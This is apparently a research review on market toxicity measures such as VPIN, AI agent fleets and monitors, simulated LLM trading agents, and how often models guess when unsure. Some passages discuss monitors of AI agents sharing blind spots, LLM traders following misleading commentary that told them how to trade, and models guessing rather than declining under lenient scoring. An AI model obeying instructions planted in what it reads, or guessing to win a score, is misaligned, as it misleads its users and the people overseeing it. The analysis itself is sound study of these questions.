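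Andersen and Bondarenko removed the effect of trading speed by replacing the one-minute bars with blocks of a fixed number of contracts, so that faster trading no longer meant fewer labels per bucket. This reversed the measure's link with volatility. Its correlation with the VIX was +0.24 with one-minute bars, but −0.21 with blocks of 5,000 contracts, −0.40 with blocks of 1,000, and −0.58 with individual trades. The version based on individual trades stayed flat during the crash and dropped as prices rebounded.

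Their partial explanation is that short-term price moves reverse more often in a volatile market. Blocks labelled as buying then alternate with blocks labelled as selling and cancel out within each bucket. If so, a low average imbalance doesn't mean trading is safe for a market maker, who can lose heavily in a market that swings both ways.

An indicator that keeps the sign of the imbalance looks more promising for the crash. Andersen and Bondarenko averaged signed imbalances, so that buying in one bucket could offset selling in another, and found that selling pressure built from about 1 p.m. New York time until the end of the fall. They caution that this measure follows the price closely, so it may explain a fall as it happens without predicting it.

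### The reply, and a test with known buyers and sellers

Easley, López de Prado and O'Hara (2014) replied in *VPIN and the Flash Crash* that their critics had attacked "a methodology we do not advocate". They had a point, since most of the original critique concerned the tick-rule version, which they had replaced by then. But Andersen and Bondarenko had also tested the bulk version, and its level before the crash was even less unusual than the tick-rule version's. It had been higher on 49 earlier days, or 8.1% of the sample up to then.

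The two sides disagree even about how high VPIN was before the crash. Easley and colleagues wrote in 2012 that it had passed its 90th percentile at least two hours before the crash, whichever way they classified the trades. In their reply they put it above the 99th for more than an hour. Andersen and Bondarenko put it at the 95th percentile an hour before the crash using the tick-rule version, and at the 79th using the bulk version. Part of the gap may come from the sample periods, since a percentile depends on which days are included. The 2012 paper's sample ran into the summer of 2011, so the 2008 financial crisis made up a smaller part of it.

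The point where the volume count starts also matters, because it determines where every later bucket begins. Andersen and Bondarenko calculated 400 tick-rule versions of the measure for 6 May, each starting 100 contracts after the last. Their values ranged from 0.52 to 0.56 at 2:30 p.m. and from about 0.66 to 0.74 half an hour later. None reached a record before the crash. Easley and colleagues had run a similar check with 1,000 starting points and considered the differences negligible. That is reasonable for a research average, but if a rule halts trading at a fixed level, an arbitrary starting point could determine whether the halt occurs.

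A deeper disagreement is about the reversed result for individual trades. Easley and colleagues attribute it to labelling errors. They argue that it is hopeless to work out who started each trade in a fast market, and that errors do less harm when trades are classified in bulk. As evidence, they point out that VPIN based on individual trades was unusually low after the crash, while the market rose by more than 4%. They thought it very unlikely that buying and selling were balanced then.

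*Assessing Measures of Order Flow Toxicity via Perfect Trade Classification* (Andersen and Bondarenko, 2013) tests two methods of classifying trades as buys or sells against exchange records from February 2006 to March 2011. The recorded best bid and ask showed which side had accepted the other's offer in more than 99.95% of trades. Labelling trades one at a time with a simple price rule misclassified 2.3% of the volume, after most errors within each bucket cancelled out. The one-minute bulk method misclassified 8.3%, and its errors grew when markets were volatile.

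With the correct labels, VPIN was still negatively related to later volatility, so mislabelling of individual trades can't explain the reversed result in E-mini futures. The bulk method's errors gave VPIN its apparent forecasting power because they grew with volume and volatility. Once Andersen and Bondarenko accounted for current volume and volatility, bulk VPIN did not improve forecasts.

This test doesn't answer the objection that correct labels show who accepted an offer, not who was better informed. A trader with private information can post a bid and wait for others to sell to it, and the label will then count the informed party as passive. A measure of toxicity could therefore be inaccurate even if every label were correct. Andersen and Bondarenko reply that Easley and colleagues used the same labels to judge accuracy in their own work. That is a fair complaint about consistency, but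 it doesn't solve the problem of identifying informed traders.

### How often the alarm would be wrong

A warning before every crash is of little use if it also sounds on many ordinary days. VPIN updates about 50 times a day, so readings in its top 1% can occur on more than 1% of the roughly 250 trading days in a year. Andersen and Bondarenko counted the days in their sample with at least one reading of the bulk version of VPIN above a given level.

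| Alarm level (percentile of all readings) | Share of days with an alarm | Days a year |
|---|---|---|
| 90th | 16.2% | about 41 |
| 95th | 8.4% | about 21 |
| 99th | 3.1% | about 8 |

Just before the crash, the bulk version was at about the 95th percentile. An alarm set at the 99th percentile would not have sounded, and one set at the 95th might or might not have. An alarm set at the 90th would have sounded in time, but it would also have sounded on about a hundred days in a two-and-a-half-year period with one flash crash. The period included the worst of the financial crisis, so some of the other alarms must have preceded large price moves of other kinds and would not have been mistakes. Still, a market maker that stopped trading at each alarm would have lost much of its business.

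Easley and colleagues used an easier test, checking whether the price moved by more than 0.75% at some point while VPIN stayed within a given band in the top quarter of its range. With their standard settings it did so 51.84% of the time, so nearly half of these alarms were false. With the settings that worked best in the same data, the figure was 78.57%, but choosing settings this way usually makes a measure look more accurate than it is. VPIN had been in its top quarter before more than 84% of the moves larger than 0.75%, but it was in that quarter a quarter of the time.

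A study from Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory, where López de Prado was a research affiliate, reported a false-alarm rate of only about 7% across many futures contracts. According to Andersen and Bondarenko's *Reflecting on the VPIN Dispute*, the researchers had searched through 16,000 combinations of settings and counted an alarm as correct if volatility was above average afterwards. Above-average volatility is much more common than a loss of liquidity. Andersen and Bondarenko ran the same test for the S&P 500 using only recent volatility as the warning signal. When volatility was above its own 90th percentile, the false-alarm rate was 1.2%, and above the 95th there were no false alarms. The comparison isn't exact, because the Berkeley study covered more varied contracts, but it shows that the test is easy to pass.

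At 2 p.m. on the day of the crash, half an hour before the fall began, bulk VPIN was at about its 80th percentile, while the VIX, divided by its average over the previous month, was close to its 99th.

Toxicity measures can also miss crashes that have nothing to do with toxic flow. On the evening of 8 June 2011, natural gas futures fell 8.1% and recovered after a few seconds. Press reports blamed either a trader who had typed an extra zero or a faulty algorithm. VPIN was low beforehand, which Easley and colleagues consider correct, since no informed trading had built up. They suggest VPIN could therefore help regulators distinguish between kinds of crash. But a market maker that relied on VPIN to decide when to withdraw would have had no warning.

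### How a public alarm changes what it predicts

The tests so far apply VPIN to past markets in which few traders could have been reacting to it. If everyone could see VPIN's warnings and trusted them, their reactions would change how often the warnings came true.

Easley, López de Prado and O'Hara, who invented the toxicity measure VPIN, hope it would keep market makers in the market by letting them manage their risk early. *The Exchange of Flow Toxicity* (2011), their paper, also proposes a futures contract on VPIN. A market maker who bought the contract would collect money when toxicity was higher than expected, which would offset its losses on trades with informed customers. But the seller would lose money just as markets came under stress. If the sellers were mostly other market makers, the contract would only change which of them ran short of money. Andersen and Bondarenko add that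 traders might manipulate the contract, because a few trades at the end of a minute can change how the VPIN formula counts the whole minute.

An alarm could also cause the exit it predicts. Suppose that a market maker earns $1 by quoting through the hour after an alarm, but loses $30 if a crash comes. In the past, 5% of alarms preceded a crash. If it stays, it can expect

0.95 × $1 − 0.05 × $30 = −$0.55

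so it leaves, even though 19 out of 20 alarms are false. If it can widen its spread and earn $2 instead, it can expect a profit of $0.40, so it stays.

The 5% crash risk comes from a period when nobody was reacting to the alarm. If several market makers leave, a crash becomes more likely for those who stay. Once the risk passes 6.25%, staying loses money even at the wider spread, so each market maker's best choice depends on what it expects the others to do. The same alarm could leave the market calm with slightly wider spreads, or cause the market makers to leave within seconds. Danielsson and Uthemann describe this problem of multiple possible outcomes for AI systems that rely on the same data.

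Market makers' reactions to the alarm make its record misleading. If they respond by managing their risk and no crash follows, a useful warning looks like a false alarm. A false alarm will also look accurate if they all leave in response and the price collapses. To measure the alarm's accuracy, a researcher would have to hide it from some traders or markets and compare the results.

The effect on claim (b) depends on who gets the warning. An agent with a reliable private warning has a reason to leave first, while agents without one keep trading, as the conjecture predicts. If the warning is public, agents with poor forecasts get it at the same time as the best forecasters, and any difference in who gets out comes from speed. Publishing a good measure would therefore make who leaves depend less on capability, but could make it more likely that everyone leaves together.

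Regulators face a similar problem if they act on VPIN themselves. Easley and colleagues suggest that exchanges could slow or halt trading when VPIN is high. But if traders know that trading halts when VPIN reaches its 90th percentile, those who want to sell have a reason to do so before then.

### Looking for informed traders in prediction markets

Newer markets could avoid some of VPIN's problems. On Polymarket, a prediction market, people trade contracts that pay $1 if an event happens and nothing otherwise. A public blockchain records the direction of each trade and the account, or wallet, behind it, so nobody has to guess who was buying. Toxic flow there comes largely from people with inside information. Hours before the American and Israeli strike on Iran in February 2026, six newly created wallets bought "Yes" contracts for as little as ten cents and together made about $1.2 million.

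*ForesightFlow* (Nechepurenko, 2026) adapts three measures to these markets: PIN, VPIN and how far each order moves the price. It also proposes a score, which is the share of the total price move that took place before the news became public. If a contract opens at 10 cents, trades at 70 cents just before the first news report and ends at $1, then 60 of the 90 cents came early, and the score is about 0.67. The score can be calculated only after the event, so it can't serve as a warning, but it is meant to label past cases that can then be used to train a detector that works while the market is open.

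The early results are mostly negative. In a pilot on 725 markets, Nechepurenko used each market's settlement time as a proxy for the time of the news, and the score didn't separate these markets from a matched control group. The documented cases of suspected insider trading were also on questions with a deadline ("Will X happen by this date?"), which the original score didn't cover. He has since extended the score to those questions. He also concludes that identifying informed trading requires information about the wallets, such as their age and where their money came from. Unlike VPIN, this approach depends on who is trading as well as on how prices and volumes move.

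### What would count as toxicity among AI agents

Many AI agents will deal with one another without an order book or a market price. An agent might accept repair jobs, lend computing time or answer other agents' requests for data. The closest equivalent to toxic order flow would be requests that harm the agent that accepts them because the sender knows something it doesn't.

If an agent gains $1 from each honest request and loses $20 from each fraudulent one, it breaks even when one request in 21, or 4.8%, is fraudulent. The fraudulent share plays the same role as PIN, and once it passes that level, the agent has reason to raise its price or stop accepting requests. But the agent may not discover a fraud until weeks later, so a monitor that needs a quicker answer would have to use a substitute, such as a sudden rise in the number of requests or in their similarity. The concern, as in the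 VPIN dispute, is that a substitute that rises whenever agents are busy could seem to predict trouble without detecting any fraud.

Nagaraj and Lee (2026), in *Agentic AI Systems and Financial Stability*, suggest other quantities to watch. The two economists, who work in the US Federal Reserve System, model a fleet of agents built on one AI model. In one part of their theory, a harmful action by one agent makes harmful actions by others more likely, for instance because a successful trick spreads through a shared tool. If μ₀ is the rate at which each agent would cause harm by itself and η is the average number of further harmful actions that each one directly triggers, then the long-run rate per agent is

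μ₀ / (1 − η)

Contagion doubles the rate of harm when η = 0.5 and multiplies it by ten when η = 0.9. When η reaches 1, there is no stable rate. A monitor that could estimate η could therefore measure how close the fleet was to a runaway cascade, even while there were still few incidents.

Estimating it would be difficult because a count of incidents may not distinguish shared causes from contagion. If a bad software update makes a hundred agents fail in the same minute, their failures cluster in time just as they would if each had triggered the next. Nagaraj and Lee model the two separately, but their numbers are illustrative, and they describe fitting the model to data from real systems as the main open problem.

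Adding more monitors may not help much either. Nagaraj and Lee derive a limit on detection that holds for any number of monitors. If all the monitors share a blind spot that covers 2% of problems, together they will miss at least 2%. Monitors are likely to share some blind spots with the agents they check if both run on the same AI model.

### Whether the warning comes soon enough

Even an accurate alarm is useful only if the delay in detecting a problem plus the time needed to act is shorter than the time to failure.

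VPIN responds slowly because it averages over 50 buckets. If it stands at 0.30, roughly its average in E-mini futures, and all the trading in every later bucket is on one side, each new bucket with an imbalance of 1 replaces an old one with an imbalance of about 0.30. VPIN then rises by 0.70 / 50 = 0.014 per bucket and takes 15 buckets to reach 0.50. In the busiest month of Andersen and Bondarenko's longer sample, an average-sized bucket took 4.5 minutes to fill, so the delay would be a little over an hour. If trading sped up to one bucket a minute, the delay would be fifteen minutes, still longer than the thirteen-minute fall in futures on 6 May 2010.

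VPIN could give a useful warning only if toxic flow built up well before the price collapsed, which is disputed. Averaging over fewer buckets would shorten VPIN's delay, but chance imbalances would then set off more false alarms.

Some failures may leave no time to act on a warning. Nagaraj and Lee distinguish harm that someone can reverse from harm that is permanent once an agent has acted. For permanent harm, they prove that every policy of monitoring and intervening while the agents run gives the same probability of eventual disaster. The proof assumes that monitors can't affect the rate at which such events arrive, so it doesn't apply to every harmful trade. Exchanges can pause trading or cancel a sale at one cent, as they did in 2010. But if an agent sends a payment that no one can recover, an alarm based on the payment's effects will come too late.

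## What do AI trading agents do when a simulated market comes under stress?

In the simulations published so far, AI agents under stress mostly keep trading or sell everything they hold, and the more capable ones don't clearly stop first. These results depend heavily on each simulation's rules, which often determine in advance who can leave the market. The market makers in *Behavioral Prior Elicitation via LLM for Heterogeneous-Agent Bitcoin Flash-Crash Simulation* are designed to leave, while in other simulations the market maker can't. The claim that withdrawal rises with capability seems not to have been tested directly.

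### Simple learners that leave too soon

Anand, Kazinnik and colleagues (2026), in *Ex Machina*, give the full design of the experiment in which trial-and-error learners took their money out of an investment too early. Fifty investors each hold one share in a fund, and 30 of them choose whether to redeem it now or wait. Redeeming pays 1. If W other investors redeem, waiting pays

2θ × (50 − 1.25W) / (50 − W)

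where θ is the strength of the fund's investments, on a scale from 0 to 1. The 1.25 is there because the fund has to sell assets in a hurry, and gives up 1.25 of them to pay out 1.

When θ = 0.6, waiting pays 1.20 if nobody else redeems, 1.00 if 20 others do and 0.79 if all 29 do, so the best choice depends on what the others will do. An investor should always redeem when θ is below 0.5 and always wait when it is above about 0.77.

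One set of runs used Q-learning, a simple method in which a program keeps a running estimate of what each action has earned and usually picks the action with the higher estimate. The Q-learners were not given the formula. In another set, every investor was a copy of DeepSeek's R1, a language model, which received the formula in its instructions and reasoned about it.

Both types chose correctly when θ was very low or very high. In between, the Q-learners all redeemed below about 0.56 and all waited above it. The language models split despite having identical instructions. Some expected the other agents to wait, some assumed an even chance of redemption, and some planned for the worst case.

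Anand and colleagues then added default risk by making θ the probability that the fund's investments pay off. If the investments fail, those who waited get nothing. The average payoff stayed the same, and the language models hardly changed their behaviour, but the Q-learners now redeemed together when θ was below roughly 0.85. At θ = 0.8 this is a mistake, because waiting pays 1.60 on average if nobody else redeems and 1.05 even if everyone else does.

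The mistake comes from how they learn. After each wait, a Q-learner's new estimate is 90% of the old one plus 10% of the latest payoff. Suppose it correctly values waiting at 1.60, and then five defaults occur in a row. The estimate falls to 1.60 × 0.9⁵ = 0.94, less than the certain 1 from redeeming, so the Q-learner stops waiting. It can then correct the estimate only when it tries waiting at random, which it does less and less often. A run of five defaults has only about a one in 3,000 chance at θ = 0.8, but training lasts 500,000 rounds.

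When each investor instead saw only a noisy reading of θ, the language models all reasoned that the others would redeem below some cut-off, and together they came close to the theoretical prediction. At θ = 0.55, 16 of the models redeemed and 14 waited because their readings differed. The Q-learners again redeemed too much when the readings were imprecise, though less than under default risk.

This looks like the reverse of claim (b), since the agents that understood the situation less well left more often. But the two types differed in information as well as ability, and a language model shown only a history of payoffs might have made the same mistake. The models were also instructed to maximise their return, which makes it correct to ignore risk. An owner who wanted caution might get different behaviour.

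Anand and colleagues ran language models and Q-learners separately, but their formula suggests that in a mixed group, the language models could redeem because the cruder Q-learners do. At θ = 0.6 with default risk, the Q-learners redeem. If they make up 15 of the 30 investors, a language model that expects only them to redeem earns 1.07 by waiting. If they make up 21, it earns 0.98 by waiting, so it should redeem too.

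### Selling out and stopping are different

An investor can leave the fund only by redeeming. In a share market, an agent can either stop trading and keep its shares or sell them all, and these choices have opposite effects on the price.

In Wang and Saxena's *Trading Agents or Market Crashers?*, three language models each answered 324 questions about what to do with a holding of 300 shares. The questions varied the recent price change, whether the holding was already losing money, and whether false bad news had just appeared. Simulated agents then traded according to the probabilities measured in those answers. The last column of the table shows how far the price fell in a simulated crash the size of the one in 2010 when 400 agents using the same model were trading. Without them, the price fell 9.2%.

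| Model | Sold after the false headline | Response to falling prices alone | Fall with 400 agents |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 77% | Did not trade | 9.2% |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | 100% | Often sold after a large fall if already losing money | 17.3% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 100% | Often bought with a new holding, sometimes sold a losing one | 10.8% |

When the models sold in response to the headline, they sold all or nearly all of their holding. With 400 agents, the headline caused a crash of at least 5% in every run, whichever model the agents used, and the average fall was about 9.6%.

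The speed of the selling explains much of the price fall. The 400 agents hold 120,000 shares in total. Value traders in the simulation buy 80 shares a second for every dollar that the price is below its true value of $100. If the agents sold all their shares evenly over ten minutes, they would sell 200 a second, which the value traders would absorb once the price was $2.50 too low. But the agents all decide within four minutes of the headline and sell as many as 500 shares a second, which the value traders absorb only once the price is $6.25 too low. The simulated fall was even larger, probably because the orders arrived in bursts and each one moved the price further once it was already volatile.

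The 2010-sized crash got worse when the DeepSeek agents made decisions every minute instead of every four minutes, with the fall reaching 35.9%. These agents were taking liquidity throughout, so the harm came from their trading.

Luna did nothing when prices fell, and a market of 400 Luna agents fell no further than a market with no AI agents. Luna also held back more when it doubted the news. The researchers replayed four old hoaxes, and on two of them Luna chose to hold in 318 of 324 decisions, nearly always saying that the item needed confirmation. DeepSeek and Gemini sold in at least 90% of theirs. The experiment didn't rank the models by ability, so it can't show that Luna, the model that withdrew, was more capable than the other two.

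Wang and Saxena also ran a market in which agents used the three models in equal numbers. The 2010-sized fall reached 12.8%, close to the 12.4% average of the three single-model markets. The Luna agents in this mixture stood aside while others sold, as the conjecture describes, but their absence did not worsen the fall because they had never been buying.

The loss of buyers is far more serious. As a robustness check, the researchers halved the number of value traders. The same selling program then lowered the price by 18.4% without any AI agents, slightly more than the 17.3% fall with all the value traders and 400 DeepSeek agents. This supports claim (d), that the agents who remain determine the outcome, provided that those who leave would have bought. It can't show that buyers would leave, because the value traders in the simulation never do.

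Two automatic controls outside the language model worked by forcing agents to stop. One freezes new orders for ten minutes after a sudden drop, and the other ends an agent's trading once it has lost 3% of a full position. With both controls, the average fall after the false headline was 1.1%, and the 2010-sized crash stayed at 9.2%. A stop-loss at the same 3% limit, which sells the agent's shares instead of ending its trading, made the price fall by more than half in 400 of 450 shocks. The standard American trading pause for large shares never started in 300 headline runs, because it compares the price with its average over the previous five minutes, which was also falling.

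The false-headline result doesn't depend much on using stored answers. In a check with more than 10,000 live decisions, Luna received prices that its own agents had moved, and the market crashed as often as before.

### Stronger models act more alike

If capable agents behave alike, they are more likely to withdraw together. In *Why Better Models Can Create Riskier Systems*, Ross, So and colleagues (2026) gave seven language models the same 64 trading scenarios. They removed the part of each model's orders that responded to the gap between the price and the asset's value, then compared what was left. It matched more closely between models that scored higher on general tests of ability. Whether two models came from the same company made no reliable difference.

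The similarity limits how much a crowd of agents can average out its errors. If the remainders have variance σ² and an average correlation of ρ, the variance of the average over N agents is

(1 − ρ)σ² / N + ρσ²

Only the first term shrinks as N grows. In this experiment σ² was 0.021 and the second term was 0.010, so even an unlimited number of such agents would remove only about half of the variance.

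The link with ability is based on 21 pairs of models, but each model appears in six of them, so the evidence is weaker than 21 independent observations would be. The strongest model tested was Claude Sonnet 4.6, and the pattern may not hold for stronger ones. We also can't tell from similarity whether capable agents would all leave or all stay.

A second experiment by Ross and colleagues comes closer to claim (b). They simulated a market in which the asset's value jumped from 100 to 120 and later dropped to 90. Each run contained one language model and traders who bought and sold at random. When only AI agents traded, the three models differed in how much they bought or sold per dollar of mispricing.

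| Model | General ability (Chatbot Arena score) | Order size per dollar of mispricing | Average pricing error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.0 Flash Lite | 1330 | 1.51 | 1.33 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 1378 | 1.25 | 1.69 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 1467 | 1.15 | 2.10 |

The most capable model traded least for a given mispricing, about 24% less than the least capable one, and left the price furthest from the true value. This fits claim (b) if withdrawal means acting less. But with only three models, the order could easily be due to chance. Ross and colleagues also measured order size over the whole run, so the most capable model may trade cautiously in all conditions rather than withdraw under stress. The market maker kept a fixed spread of 0.5% and couldn't withdraw.

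The models ranked differently in another set of runs, where they read misleading commentary in every round claiming that the asset's stated value was much too high. When all the traders were AI agents, the average pricing error was five to seven times as large as in a market of random traders. Only 42% of Sonnet's orders moved the price towards the true value, compared with 54% for Haiku and 68% for Gemini 2.0 Flash. The commentary also told agents to trade on the lower value, so the test partly measures how readily a model obeys text it reads. Still, Sonnet, the most capable model, stayed active and did worst on this measure, which is evidence against claim (c), that the agents that remain are crude or misaligned.

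### Market makers that learn their own prices

None of the language models in these experiments was a market maker. In *The Impact of Market Informedness on Market Makers' Profitability*, Ochedzan and Antulov-Fantulin (2026) trained four types of market maker by reinforcement learning, which rewards a program for profitable choices over many trials. Two types received a noisy estimate of the asset's true value and two did not. In each pair, one type was more averse to holding inventory.

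In calm markets, the better-informed market makers quoted average spreads of 2.79 and 2.80 ticks, while the uninformed ones quoted 2.41 and 2.64. The better-informed ones therefore gave customers somewhat worse terms, a mild case of claim (b). But these are averages over whole runs, and none of the four types changed its average spread much when more of its customers were informed. The researchers also fixed the rules for cancelling orders, so the market makers couldn't learn to leave the market.

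Inventory had a much stronger effect. A market maker holding too many shares typically moved its sell offer 1.6 to 3.2 times closer to the middle of the market and offered 35% to 120% more shares there. We would expect this if risk limits explain much of what looks like withdrawal.

The market makers also did worst when informed customers were rare. In the calm setting, the four types together lost 1.18 per run when 1% of customers were informed and earned 14.92 when 90% were. Without informed trading, the price drifted away from the true value and then snapped back, which hurt market makers holding large inventories. Informed trading cost them money on individual orders but kept the price closer to the true value. A market maker that left whenever informed trading increased might give up its most profitable periods.

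### When a simulation assumes that liquidity retreats

*Decorrelating the Advice Layer* (Kohli, 2026) simulates AI advisers that manage portfolios for many clients. The advisers follow fixed rules, and their opinions are set to be as similar to one another as those of real language models. Some cut their holdings when volatility rises, and others halve them after a 15% loss. A trade of a given size moves the price more when volatility is high, which represents liquidity providers retreating. This retreat is an assumption of the simulation, so it can't count as evidence for claim (a).

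When the simulation replayed the actual returns of 2020, advisers that together held 10% of the market and reduced their holdings on the same signal added 8.6 percentage points to a fall of 39.7%. In a replay of 2008, they made the final low 1.5 points shallower because they sold early and bought back before the market reached the bottom. An early exit can therefore do less damage in a slow decline than in a fast one.

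Kohli found that using ten equally popular AI models instead of one dominant one made no measurable difference to market-wide selling. This seems to conflict with Ross and colleagues' finding that similar models create a shared risk, but their market had only one asset, while Kohli's had 20. An adviser with a strong opinion about one share usually buys it by selling another, which has little effect on the market as a whole. A false signal that reached every model did lower the whole market in Kohli's simulation. Spreading trades over several days, varying the advisers' rules and capping their combined trading reduced the worst five-day falls by 63%.

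*Herding and Liquidity in Order-Book Markets. II* (2026) tests claim (d) more directly, since its market makers do leave. It links two simulated markets and puts one under stress. Market makers with limited funding then leave the calm market, where the number active falls from 10 to about 6.5. Yet the calm market shows almost no sign of a liquidity shortage, because its price is anchored to the asset's underlying value. Like the value traders in the language-model simulations, this anchor limits the damage that departing market makers can do.

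### The experiment that would test claim (b)

No published study seems to put stronger and weaker models in one market, give each the option to leave, and record which stop trading first, though such an experiment would not be hard to build. The field is large enough that one may have gone unnoticed. *Agentic Trading* (Xia, You and colleagues, 2026) counts 80 studies that test trading agents in simulations, on historical data or in live markets.

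A test of this question needs market makers that run on weak, medium and strong models, preferably from the same company, to avoid mistaking differences between companies' models for differences in ability. All of them should start with the same money, inventory limits and information, and decide equally often. Each could keep its quotes, widen its spread, offer smaller quantities or cancel all its orders. Crude market makers would follow a fixed pricing rule, and a separate group of patient buyers would trade on the asset's value. Further runs could give some agents faster decisions or an accurate warning of danger, to test the effects of speed and detection separately from general ability.

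Three kinds of stress would help tell the explanations apart. In one, more customers know the asset's true value. In another, a large seller with no special information pushes the price down. In the third, the agents receive a false alarm and nothing else changes. Each run also needs a calm period, to check whether a model that trades little in a crash has withdrawn or always trades little.

The researchers should record how long price falls last, as well as each agent's quotes, inventory and exit time. Aldridge shows that volatility alone may not distinguish a market full of herd-followers from one whose traders trade against the trend. In one example where both markets are equally volatile, runs of falling prices last 6.3 periods on average with herd-followers and 1.2 with traders who go against the trend.

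| Explanation | Who should stop first | What else should happen |
|---|---|---|
| Capable agents withdraw | Strong models, before they reach their inventory limits | The gap between strong and weak models is larger under stress than in calm periods |
| Risk limits bind | Agents whose inventories fill up first, whatever their model | Higher limits delay the exits |
| Agents act alike | Agents using the same model, at nearly the same time | Mixing different models spreads out the exits |
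| Weaker agents overreact | Weak models, including after false alarms | Strong models keep quoting |
| Better forecasters adjust their prices | Weak or crude market makers, as they run out of money | Strong models widen their spreads, then take over the remaining customers |

Claim (d) needs a further comparison. Suppose a market has 20 strong and 20 weak market makers, and 15 strong and 5 weak ones leave. The researchers could repeat the run with the same sequence of random events but remove 10 of each, which would also leave 20 market makers. If the price strays further from the true value in the first market, the loss of strong market makers matters in itself. If the two prices are equally wrong, the damage comes from having fewer market makers, regardless of their ability.

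Agents in the same market influence one another, so each run counts as one observation. If strong models left first in 60% of runs, researchers would need about 200 runs to have an 80% chance of distinguishing this from a coin toss. They should also avoid replaying famous crashes, because models may recognise them. When Wang and Saxena replayed an old hoax with its original wording, Gemini usually recognised the event and sold in 28% of decisions. After they changed one name, it sold in 96%.

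## Do more capable AI systems hold back more when they are unsure?

More capable AI systems do not reliably hold back more when they are unsure. In October 2026, two of the strongest language models had almost the same general ability, yet one guessed on half of the questions it failed to answer correctly, while the other guessed on about a tenth. Restraint seems to depend mostly on what developers reward in training and what rules operators set. This evidence counts against claim (b), that withdrawal rises with capability.

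*AbstentionBench* (Kirichenko, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a dog owner who asks how much prednisone to give when the prescription is 5 mg per kilogram. The question leaves out the dog's weight, so the right response is to ask for it.

Responding well to uncertainty takes both calibration and abstention. Calibration is the match between how sure a system is and how often it is right. If it is 70% sure of each of 100 answers, about 70 should be right. Abstention means declining to answer or act when unsure. A model can be well calibrated without ever abstaining. For example, it might answer "50 mg" while giving that answer a 10% chance of being right. A model that abstains all the time, even on easy questions, may be badly calibrated.

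A system can also stop for reasons unrelated to its own doubts. A safety policy may forbid medical answers, or a request may time out before the model has finished. Artificial Analysis' *Gemini 4 Argon* (2026), a review by a company that tests AI models, describes a Google feature that pauses and resumes long responses to avoid such time-outs. The automatic pauses at trading firms in 2010 also came from outside rules. Counting these stops as caution would overestimate how much a system holds back.

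### How often the leading models guess

Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1* tests factual knowledge in fields such as law, health and software engineering. One result is what the company calls the hallucination rate, which measures how often a model guesses when it doesn't give the right answer:

guessing rate = wrong answers / (wrong answers + partly right answers + questions declined)

The rate is the number of wrong answers divided by the total of wrong answers and declined questions, so it leaves out right answers. A model that gets 60 of 100 questions right, gets 10 wrong and declines 30 has a rate of 10/40, or 25%.

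In November 2026 the rate was 59% for OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra (Artificial Analysis, *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index*, 2026). In late October it was 50% for Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5, 11% for Google's Gemini 4 Carbon and 4% for Gemini 4 Argon (Artificial Analysis, *Gemini 4 Carbon is the new #1*, 2026). Each model ran at its highest effort setting, which controls how long it reasons before answering.

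On the company's general ability index, GPT-6.2 Astra came second to Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2. At the end of October, Carbon scored 59, Opus 5.5 scored 58 and Argon scored 50.

The table estimates what four of these models did with every 100 questions, based on their published accuracy figures, guessing rates and net scores (right answers minus wrong ones). It lists the most capable model first.

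| Model | Right | Wrong | Declined or partly right | Guessing rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 79 | 12 | 9 | about 57% |
| Gemini 4 Carbon | 58 | 5 | 37 | 11% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 65 | 17 | 17 | 50% |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 48 | 2 | 50 | 4% |

The most capable model declined least and the least capable most, the reverse of claim (b). This is partly unsurprising, since a model that knows more has less to decline.

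A model can have a high guessing rate without being reckless. Suppose two models each hold false beliefs about 10 of the 100 questions, and decline whenever they have no belief. One knows 50 answers and declines 40 questions, so it guesses on 10 of the 50 it doesn't answer correctly, a rate of 20%. The other knows 80 and declines 10, so it guesses on 10 of 20, a rate of 50%. The second model's rate is higher only because it knows more, since both are equally restrained. This could explain part of Fable 5.2's rate, but not why Opus 5.5 gave more than three times as many wrong answers as Carbon, a model of about the same ability.

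The rate also does not distinguish poor calibration from a failure to abstain. A model may give a wrong answer because its confidence was too high or because it answered despite low confidence.

Carbon's rate was 4% at medium effort and 11% at high effort, so the same model guessed more when it reasoned for longer. LFM3-1.7B, a tiny model, had the third-lowest rate in the test, 8%. On an older version of the test, Artificial Analysis found that the even smaller MiniCPM5-1B had the lowest rate, 1%. A model that declined every question would have a rate of zero, so a low rate alone doesn't show good judgment.

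That older version also lets us compare two models of equal general ability. In September, Argon and GPT-6 Astra both scored 53 on the general index, but Argon's guessing rate was 15% and Astra's was 51%. Astra answered 63% of the questions correctly and Argon 50%, but their net scores were almost the same, at 43 and 42, because Astra's extra guessing added about as many wrong answers as right ones. After Artificial Analysis revised the questions in October, Argon's guessing rate dropped from 15% to 4%, so these rates depend a good deal on the questions.

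The general index itself partly measures restraint, since 5% of the score rewards not guessing (Artificial Analysis, 2026). If that part is 100 minus the guessing rate, it gave Carbon about two points more than Opus 5.5 (0.05 × 39), which is more than Carbon's overall lead.

As Google's models have become more capable, they have sometimes held back more when unsure and sometimes less. In November 2025, Gemini 3 Pro was 14 points more accurate than the previous leader but still had a high guessing rate, according to The Decoder's *Gemini 3 Pro tops new AI reliability benchmark*. The Decoder's *Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview tops Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index* reports that its successor, Gemini 3.1 Pro, had a guessing rate 38 percentage points lower. But from Argon to Carbon, both ability and the guessing rate rose.

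### Why training can discourage restraint

Suppose a right answer earns one point, a wrong answer costs k points and declining earns nothing. A model with probability p of being right can expect p − k(1 − p) points from answering, so it should answer when

p > k / (1 + k)

If wrong answers carry no penalty, the model should always answer. With a penalty of k = 1, as in the net score, it should answer when it is more than 50% sure, and with k = 9, when it is more than 90% sure. Artificial Analysis (2025) argued that grading without a penalty gives developers a reason to build models that attempt every question. The penalty also affects which model is better for a user. By the figures in the table, Opus 5.5 beats Carbon until k reaches about 0.6, after which Carbon is better.

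If the scoring rule is fixed, a more able model should normally hold back less, because it is more likely to be correct and so reaches the rule's threshold for answering on more questions.

Claim (b) can still hold when conditions change and only some agents notice, as when one of two market makers spots toxic order flow and stops quoting while the other continues. For this to happen, the capable agent has to stay calibrated in unfamiliar conditions and be penalized for its mistakes. If there is no penalty (k = 0), it should continue however unsure it is.

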